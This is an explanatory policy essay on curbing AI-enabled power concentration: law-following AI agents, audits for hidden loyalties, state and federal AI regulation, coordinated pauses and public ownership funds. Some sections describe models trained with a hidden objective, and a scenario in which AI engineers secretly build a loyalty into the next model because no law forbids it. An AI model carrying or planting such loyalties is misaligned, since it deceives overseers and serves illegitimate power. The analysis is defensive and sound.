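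Such an agent would do its employer's lawful work like any other agent. But it would refuse to forge evidence, tap a judge's phone without a warrant, or turn military weapons on a legislature. The law is an attractive standard because a society has already debated its laws and has courts to interpret them, whereas a few people at a company decide what counts as ethical behaviour for a model.

Often nobody can be sure what the law is until a court has ruled. An agent could deal with this by comparing the two mistakes it might make. If *q* is the probability that a court would find an order illegal, it should refuse when:

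*q* × (harm from obeying an illegal order) > (1 − *q*) × (harm from refusing a legal one)

Suppose the president orders robots to surround the legislature, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that this is illegal. If wrongly obeying would do 100 units of harm and wrongly refusing would do 5, the expected harm is 20 units from obeying and 4 from refusing, so the agent refuses. If the order is instead to issue a building permit, and wrongly obeying would do only 1 unit of harm, the expected harm from obeying falls to 0.2 with the other numbers unchanged, so the agent obeys. An agent like this would be cautious where mistakes are hard to reverse and would obey more readily elsewhere. However, someone would have to choose the numbers, and a president would want to control that choice.

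There are several good objections to this proposal. Many laws are bad, and an agent that obeyed all of them in an autocracy would do the work of the secret police. An elected leader can also change the laws before giving the orders, which is how most executive coups work. Government lawyers can supply convenient interpretations, as the US Justice Department's did in 2002 when they advised that brutal interrogations weren't torture. And since almost everyone breaks minor rules, an agent that refused to take part in any breach would be very frustrating to work with. The proposal would work best for a core of serious laws, in a country whose courts are still independent.

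In one Forethought scenario, a developer trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The AI engineers then agree to build a secret loyalty into the next model, because no law forbids it. Requiring AI to follow the law is therefore a useful minimum in an army or a ministry, but it can't protect against acts that legislators haven't thought of.

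### Checking models for hidden loyalties

None of these rules would restrain a model that only pretended to follow them. Auditors can look for a secret loyalty in a model's behaviour, in its internal workings, and in the records of how the developer trained it. Forethought recommends examining the training data and code as well as the model, because they could show how a loyalty was introduced.

Access to training records seems to matter a great deal in an audit. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its internals or training data, failed. The objective had nothing to do with loyalty to a person, and the teams knew there was something to find. A real auditor wouldn't know that, and a chief executive trying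 to hide a loyalty in their company's model would have far more resources than the researchers did.

The auditor also needs to be confident that the records are complete. If the person who planted the loyalty can edit the training logs, he can remove the evidence. Forethought therefore wants security strong enough to stop a developer's most senior executives, as well as thieves and spies. That would be unusual, since security teams normally report to those executives.

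### Who can rewrite the rules?

The same difficulty affects nearly every check in this section. A developer can amend its specification, retrain its model, choose its auditors and dismiss its head of security. Founders can vote to change a charter. Forethought concedes "a real risk" that a leader would remove many of the safeguards on the way to taking power.

Part of its reply is that no leader could remove all the safeguards alone. A developer could build limits into the systems it supplies to a government, and a president would then need the developer's help to lift them. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company's limits were only written terms. A company's chief executive, in turn, can't repeal a law or cancel a government inspection. Companies and governments would each control some of the safeguards against the other, which works as long as they don't conspire.

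Publishing a model's specification helps because anyone can see when it changes and compare it with the model's answers. Employees can also point to a published rule when they refuse to break it. If Anthropic deleted its rule about when its models should refuse Anthropic's own requests, journalists would notice within hours, but they wouldn't notice if it kept the rule and trained an unreleased model differently. Detecting that requires someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, who is an outside examiner with nearly the same access as an employee.

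A developer could also require several people to approve any change to a model's basic rules. If a chief executive had a 30% chance of persuading each approver, he would have about a 3% chance (0.3³) of persuading all three, provided they decided independently. If he appointed them all and paid them in shares, his chance could still be close to 30%. A single approver he can't appoint, pay or dismiss would be a stronger check than several he can.

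## What can legislatures, regulators and courts do about private AI power?

Governments can provide approvers whom a chief executive can't dismiss, such as judges and state inspectors. But the laws in force in December 2026 mostly require AI developers to disclose what they are doing and to manage dangers such as biological weapons. Few limit how much power a developer or those who control it may have.

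### What is in force

The EU has the strictest rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and summarise their training data. Developers of the largest models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute above 10^25 operations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. The duties mostly concern models offered in the EU, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

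California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

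New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes both as transparency measures and notes that Anthropic backed them. In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), one sets up a process for recognising independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire them, and the other requires auditors to register by 2029.

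Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September 2026, Trump signed a White House accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. The Associated Press reports that it relies largely on companies having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation.

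### Competition law and lawsuits

Competition law is meant to limit private economic power. US authorities can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition, and they can sue a company that uses unfair methods to gain or keep a monopoly. But a monopoly is legal if the company won it with a better product, so an AI developer that pulled far ahead through its own research might break no competition law.

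Antitrust cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. If an AI developer's output doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years. The judge banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but he let it keep Chrome.

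Companies can also combine without a conventional merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its models without buying the company. The British competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger but allowed it.

Competition authorities could do more with their existing powers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, that the agency enforce the law much more aggressively against AI companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of the delay of enforcement by setting rules in advance, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse of monopoly first. For example, the Act forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services above competitors'.

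Courts can also make a developer pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei wants any new federal law to leave this liability intact, even for companies that obey the new rules. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough because companies' incentives still wouldn't match the public interest. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns, so a company worth $2 trillion would lose no more from a $20 trillion disaster than from a $2 trillion one. Liability also does little about concentrated power, because someone whose vote has come to matter less has no obvious claim for damages.

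### Disclosure and audits

A disclosure law forces a company to give outsiders information they can use in court, in the press or in an election. It works less well if the company can choose what to write. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one as its actual policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game.

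Audits are meant to solve this problem. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would make large frontier developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the bill would bar states from regulating AI development for three years.

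The draft's definition of catastrophic risk, like the one in California's law, leaves little room for secret loyalties. It covers foreseeable risks that weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or AI acting without meaningful human oversight will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Legislators could fix this by expanding the definition to include secret loyalties and the use of models to gain power illegally.

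Embedded evaluators would see more than a visiting auditor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer host a team of them to check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz says neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. Karpf expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed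 in 2001.

METR publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report weeks before the company's stock market listing, which is some evidence that Anthropic has not fully captured it as an auditor. But METR had access because Anthropic allowed it. A law could solve the main problems by guaranteeing evaluators access, paying them from a levy on all developers, and barring them from working for a developer for a few years afterwards.

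### Licences and regulators

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission to release a model, and perhaps to train one. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his template, since an aircraft must pass its inspections before it can carry passengers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's accompanying proposal would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

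Licensing can address dangers that disclosure can't, because it lets officials act before anyone gets hurt. But it also makes entering the market more expensive, and inspectors often depend on the companies they inspect. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

Whether a licence restrains AI developers depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal office must test every frontier model before release. The office can't block a release, and if it misses its deadline the developer may go ahead anyway, so an understaffed office would not restrain developers.

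One alternative is an industry-run regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US stockbrokers fund and have to join. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business, under the supervision of a government agency. A similar body for AI could pay experts well and update its rules faster than Congress. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so none has much influence over it, though the fraudster Bernard Madoff did sit on the board of its predecessor. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so one of them might provide half of an AI regulator's budget and have far more influence over it.

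Congress could instead create an agency or strengthen an existing one. The most likely candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models with developers' consent. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would give it $300 million over three years, making its annual budget about a thousandth of what Anthropic alone raised in November.

### Limits on AI that improves AI, and a ban

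Amodei also wants a waiting period before a developer can use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Safety research would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A waiting period before a developer can use each new model can slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research as soon as the developer can use it. Without a waiting period, the following models take 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, so the fifth is ready after about 233 days. With a 60-day wait, the developer has to work with an older model for part of the time, and the fifth is ready after 330 days, which gives everyone else about three more months to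 react. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI criticizes the real proposal on similar grounds, saying that nothing in it would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams (2026).

Amodei presents the waiting period as a safety measure, but it would also restrain a leading developer, because a lead of a few months is worth less when progress is slower. It would be difficult to enforce, because inspectors would have to know which model had helped with which research.

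The simplest proposal is to ban superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive regulation. If it worked, a ban would prevent anyone from using superintelligence to seize power. But superintelligence is hard to define, since today's models already beat people at many things and fail at others. A US ban also wouldn't bind China, and it would leave existing models, which can already help with surveillance and persuasion, in the hands of the companies that own them.

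| Tool | Main aim | Likely effect on the concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Limiting concentration | Keeps markets open, but permits a lead that comes from better research |
| Liability | Safety | Small |
| Disclosure | Safety | Reveals a growing lead if it covers unreleased models |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Safety | Could expose secret loyalties if auditors have to look for them |
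| Licensing | Safety | May keep new competitors out |
| Industry-run regulator | Safety | May let the largest developers govern the rest |
| New agency | Safety | Moves some power from companies to officials |
| Waiting period | Safety | Slows the growth of a leader's advantage |
| Ban on superintelligence | Both | Removes the greatest source of power, but freezes the present order |

### Three competing plans

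Two of the leading developers published their plans on 30 November 2026, a few hours apart. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. The other principles are mandatory embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a rule that models can't pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Amodei would leave the thresholds to an agency such as CAISI and doesn't suggest values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

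Covering internal use matters most for limiting concentrated power. A law that covers only releases wouldn't apply to a developer's best model if the developer kept it to itself, and someone plotting to seize power needs that kind of exclusive access.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes two principles: there should be limits, which can change over time, on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on common standards, but don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the standards.

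They propose to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

*perplexity* = *e*^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. OpenAI has promised to publish its results, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the company's figures because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

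| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's memo | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would set the limits | Congress and a qualified agency | Developers, by agreement | Congress |
| What they would stop | Models without adequate safeguards, and early use of new models to build their successors | Models that pass a threshold without adequate safeguards | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced development until Congress regulates it |
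| Who would enforce them | Regulators, who could block training | Nobody named | The federal government |
| State laws | Mostly free to go further | Not discussed | Not its main concern |

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September, so its memo may describe a supplement to legislation. Its position on state laws is less clear. Stan (2026) notes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the company's chief strategist favours a state-by-state approach, which he calls reverse federalism, while its president helps fund a super PAC that wants to override the states.

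### Getting past a veto

Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them, and even a united Democratic party would need Republican votes to override him. An override takes 290 votes in the House, where the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats. Up to 31 House Republicans would therefore have to join them, along with 11 Republican senators. Bills from the outgoing Congress also expire in January, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

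Wiblin suggests four ways for Congress to act anyway:

- It can pass measures that already have support in both parties. He thinks these include tighter chip export controls and a requirement that developers protect their models from theft, and perhaps whistleblower protection too.
- It can attach provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would use one to fund CAISI.
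- Senators can question nominees for posts that deal with AI and reject those they consider unsuitable.
- Committees can make company staff testify under oath, for example about test results that a developer chose not to publish.

Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in December 2020, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. He had vetoed it partly because it didn't repeal a law that shields internet companies from liability. In late 2026, members of Congress were trying to add chip export restrictions to the latest defence bill. Amodei supports three of the bills involved, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

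States can regulate AI without Trump's signature. In March the White House proposed that Congress stop them from regulating AI development, while leaving them some powers over fraud and child protection, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that 50 different sets of rules threatened to stifle innovation. But the new Democratic majorities can decline to pass such a law. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, but Obernolte hasn't yet agreed to the changes.

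Wiblin doubts that these routes will be enough. He expects a supermajority to form only after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face hack, and wants people to draft good legislation beforehand. Congress might then pass whatever was ready, including emergency powers that nobody had examined carefully.

### What voters say they want

Republicans would be more likely to defy Trump if their voters cared about the issue. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Wiblin cites another result in which 67% thought it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These results measure unease about speed, but not who people think should slow AI down or what they would give up for it.

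Wiblin also says four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if development slows. In a 2025 Gallup survey with very similar figures, people had to choose between two options. The government could keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or it could develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The first option combines AI safety with data security, which worries people for other reasons. It is also worded as keeping rules, which sounds more moderate than creating a new agency.

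Public support for a ban is harder to judge. In a survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on superhuman AI, 64% of Americans said that such AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it met those conditions and people who never would, and only the second group clearly agrees with Sanders and Casar.

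### Why an agreed slowdown could be illegal

While Congress deliberates, developers could agree among themselves to slow down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) describes why this is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3. A penalty of 2 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice, since racing would then bring 2 points instead of 3 if the other developer slows down, and −1 instead of 0 if the other races.

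An agreement between the developers could include such a penalty, but making the agreement might be a crime. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harms, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

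The legal risk depends on how the pause works. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In the first, each developer decides for itself under public pressure, which carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but any developer can carry on. The second, a formal agreement between developers, carries the most risk. In the third, each developer has its own contract with a shared auditor. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt its rivals' work. The fourth is a law requiring all developers to stop, so stopping together wouldn't be a conspiracy.

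Developers might argue that their agreement protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering was dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic. But a developer that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government didn't. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that fear of such lawsuits already discourages developers from working together on safety. Amodei conceded in September that some useful coordination is "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

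Critics call an agreed slowdown among AI developers a cartel because it would have a cartel's effects whatever the motive. Customers would wait longer for better models, developers would have less reason to cut prices, and the leading developers would spend less on trying to overtake one another. Developers would also have to share information about their plans to check that nobody was cheating, which would make it easier to fix prices.

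In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to give competing medical suppliers a defence against antitrust claims while they coordinated deliveries during the pandemic. An exemption for AI could follow that example, with officials at the meetings, a ban on discussing prices and customers, and an expiry date. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants any mechanism to be too narrow to hide ordinary collusion. A statute, which he considers the cleanest solution, would also let people who don't own an AI company decide when to stop.

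### Would regulation protect the companies it restrains?

Regulatory capture is regulation that ends up serving the firms it is meant to restrain. The railway lawyer Richard Olney explained its appeal in 1892, when he advised a railway president who wanted to abolish the industry's new federal regulator to keep it. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision even though its oversight was minimal.

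People who accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture support different and sometimes opposite policies. Sacks, who wants less regulation, said in October 2025 that the company was using fear to obtain rules that would damage start-ups. Matt Stoller, who campaigns against monopolies, distrusts the companies as much as the rules. Anti-monopolists generally want the government to enforce competition law against dominant firms rather than make them partners in managing the market. Karpf wants stronger public enforcement. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks each of Amodei's proposals happens to benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing that Amodei wants to impose on everyone.

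Supporters of regulation reply that the proposed rules exempt small companies. The exemption protects a start-up with ten employees, but not necessarily a company that is trying to catch the leaders. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a developer that had just reached $500 million, and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Regulators could reduce the smaller developer's disadvantage by doing the testing themselves and charging companies in proportion to revenue.

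A better reply is that Amodei's November principles omit immunity from lawsuits and freedom from state laws, the two things a company seeking protection would most want. The principles would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training. The second essay also answers one of Karpf's objections by proposing that the law require embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's lobbying is evidence for the critics' view. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing them into a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would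 be much better evidence than either the essay or the October draft.

Capture could also happen unintentionally. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. A regulator that approved models one at a time would then mostly be endorsing companies that carried on as before.

### Who restrains the regulator?

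Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, makes a different objection to Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he says Amodei devotes pages to making AI behave well and none to the officials who would have the power to switch it off. An official who can stop any developer's training could delay one company, approve its rival, and ask for something in return.

Recent events give grounds for this worry. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration had few rules for deciding which frontier models to hold back. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal over a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and the vice president pressed the directors to do so. Trump has no formal say in who runs Nvidia, but his administration decides which chips the company may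 sell to China.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also handles those export licences. The New York Times reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Whatever the reason for the transfer, a regulator inside a department that also promotes an industry's exports will have trouble appearing independent.

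Congress could limit a regulator's power by letting it block a model but not order changes to it or demand a copy, so that officials couldn't use a safety law to obtain AI loyal to them. Congress could also separate the people who test a model from those who decide whether to block it, and require the regulator to publish reasons that a court could review quickly.

Deadlines are harder to get right. If a model can go ahead unless the agency objects within 60 days, an official can't pressure a company by withholding a decision. But an underfunded agency would miss its deadlines, which is the weakness the Institute for Security and Technology found in the testing framework. Congress could let a judge extend the period when the agency shows that it needs more time, and could fund the agency through a fee that the president can't withhold.

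Making the regulator independent of the president would help, if the independence lasted. In 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

Several regulators are harder to capture than one. If a federal agency and a state agency each had a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and they decided independently, there would be a 9% chance that both would approve it. But if each had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, there would be a 19% chance that at least one would block it. Letting states go further than federal law therefore gives some protection against a captured or vindictive federal regulator, but it also causes more mistaken delays. The states would need their own experts, because two agencies that relied on the same test would usually make the same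 mistake.

Restrictions on companies also don't limit the government's own AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive to get Congress's consent before deploying major AI systems, much as a president needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials. Congress could then refuse to let the president replace soldiers and civil servants with AI until it knew whose orders the AI would follow.

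## Could ownership and control of AI be shared more widely?

Giving Congress a veto over the government's AI would bring a few hundred more people into the decisions. Other proposals would give millions of people either some of the profits or a say in how companies build and use AI. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits and sharing governance as separate goals, and a government could easily achieve the first without the second.

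People can receive a payment without gaining much control over it, as in Alaska. The state has saved part of its oil revenue in a public fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 because the state was short of money. A state senator sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the governor could veto the money like any other spending. Residents who wanted the full dividend still had some control through their votes, and in 2018 they helped elect a governor who had promised to restore it.

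### Taxes and promises

The simplest way to share AI's profits is to tax them. But a developer that spends all its revenue on data centres may report no profit, however valuable it becomes. In 2025 Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on revenue from AI models, which even an unprofitable company would have to pay. Either tax would mostly benefit the countries that could collect it.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed an alternative in which a company would commit in advance to donate a large share of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The money would go to humanity broadly, especially people the technology had harmed.

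In a hypothetical example, a company promises to donate 20% of its yearly profits above 1% of world output, or $1.1 trillion. If it earned $2.1 trillion, it would donate $200 billion, about $24 for each person in the world. It would donate nothing on a profit of $100 billion. The promise is cheap to make early, when such large profits seem unlikely. A company that thought it had a one in a thousand chance of earning $2.1 trillion in a given year would expect to give up only $200 million for that year.

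Keeping the promise would be much more expensive than making it. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It dropped the limit in its 2025 restructuring, before any investor had reached it. A company rich enough to owe a windfall could also afford to fight the obligation in court or lobby for a law cancelling it, and O'Keefe and his colleagues don't claim that the clause is certain to hold.

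### What would a public fund pay?

A public wealth fund holds shares or other investments for a country's people. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* says the act would apply to leading AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue.

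The yearly payment to each person from such a fund would be:

*payment* = *s* × *V* × *d* / *N*

Here *s* is the fund's share of the companies, *V* is their total value, *d* is the fraction of the fund it pays out each year, and *N* is the number of people. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so *V* is $14 trillion. Paying 5% of the fund to 340 million Americans would give each of them about $1,030 a year, which is close to the $1,000 cheques that Fortune (2026) describes. If the fund shared the same money with everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year.

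A smaller stake would pay very little. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. At the same payout rate, each American would receive about $7 a year for every trillion dollars of OpenAI's value.

Even a 5% payout looks optimistic for Sanders's fund. It would cost $350 billion a year, more than three-fifths of the revenue of the entire cloud market, and AI developers have been spending their money on compute instead of paying dividends. The fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, reducing the public's voting power.

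Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that Norway set up its oil fund in 1990 and that the fund now holds more than $390,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year through its ordinary budget, rather than sending people cheques. The fund invests in thousands of companies outside Norway, so it can keep paying if oil prices collapse, and it may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them.

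An AI fund on Sanders's model would put all its money in one industry and take half of each company. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. One difference is that the oil belonged to the public before anyone drilled for it. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, replies that AI is also built on a public resource, humanity's accumulated writing, art and research. That is a decent argument for paying the public something, but it doesn't explain why the public should get half.

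The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has suggested taking 10% of every public company instead, according to the newsletter Forward Future. If listed American companies were worth $70 trillion, his fund would be as large as Sanders's. It would also profit if the gains from AI went to banks or factories that used it rather than to the companies that developed it. But it would miss developers that stayed private, and a 10% stake would give the public little control.

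OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported public funds with stakes in AI. Zuckerman suspects the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

### Who would vote the public's shares?

Sanders wants the public to have power as well as money. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so it could block decisions it thought would hurt citizens. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund.

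If the commission decided by majority, four people could direct half the votes at every leading American AI company. No single person or group has that much influence over the industry now. The bill calls the commission independent and bipartisan, but similar protections didn't keep the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired. Congress could reduce the danger by dividing the shares among several funds and having different bodies, such as state governments, choose the managers.

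Public ownership would also give the government a reason not to restrain the companies. The New Republic points out that taxpayers would profit from unpopular data centres and from the loss of American jobs. If a safety law reduced the companies' value by a fifth, it would cut everyone's $1,030 payment by about $200, and opponents of the law would certainly cite the loss. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about technology and democracy, would rather governments regulate AI companies as they do airlines and drug companies, according to Blueprint for Free Speech.

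### Computers that the public owns

Governments can also build data centres and let universities, small companies and public agencies use them. Public compute lets people do things with AI that no developer has approved.

Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used this approach to train Apertus, an open model released in 2025. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* says Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but is far better on transparency and respect for copyright. It warns against confusing such projects with "sovereign AI", a phrase technology companies use to sell AI systems to governments, even though the public may not control those systems.

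Money is the main limit on public AI data centres. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which would also rely on private investors. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, mostly for compute. Public data centres of the size Europe plans could help outsiders test frontier models and build specialised ones, but they couldn't keep up with the computing needed to rival the best general models for long. Officials would also have to decide who could use them, and could favour their friends unless they used independent reviewers or a lottery.

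### Bargaining over data

People who produce the information that AI developers need could demand terms for its use. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate for them. These organisations could ask for payment, reports on how a developer used the data, or limits on what it does with the resulting model.

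Vincent and colleagues argue that in a competitive market, the price of a good tends to fall to the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is almost zero because it can be copied. As a result, they argue, the companies best able to collect and process information keep most of its value, while the people who produce it have less and less reason to continue. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a few organisations or even one could end up with nearly all the wealth and information.

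Bargaining together helps because any one person's data is easy to replace. In an invented example, the archives of 100 local newspapers are worth $50 million to a developer, and any 99 of them are worth $49.9 million. A newspaper negotiating alone could get at most $100,000. If all 100 negotiated together, they could ask for up to $500,000 each. Joint bargaining could look like illegal price-fixing, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create exemptions from competition law.

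They don't think regulation or open models are enough on their own. AI companies have the political influence to weaken regulation, and countries have trouble coordinating it. People need capital to profit from open models, which may also stay behind the best closed ones.

Developers can refuse to make a deal, and this is a bigger problem than Vincent and colleagues suggest. A Canadian law passed in 2023 let news organisations bargain together for payment from the largest internet platforms. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. AI developers have already trained on much of what people have published, so producers have the most leverage when they hold new information that developers can't easily scrape, such as hospital records or this week's news.

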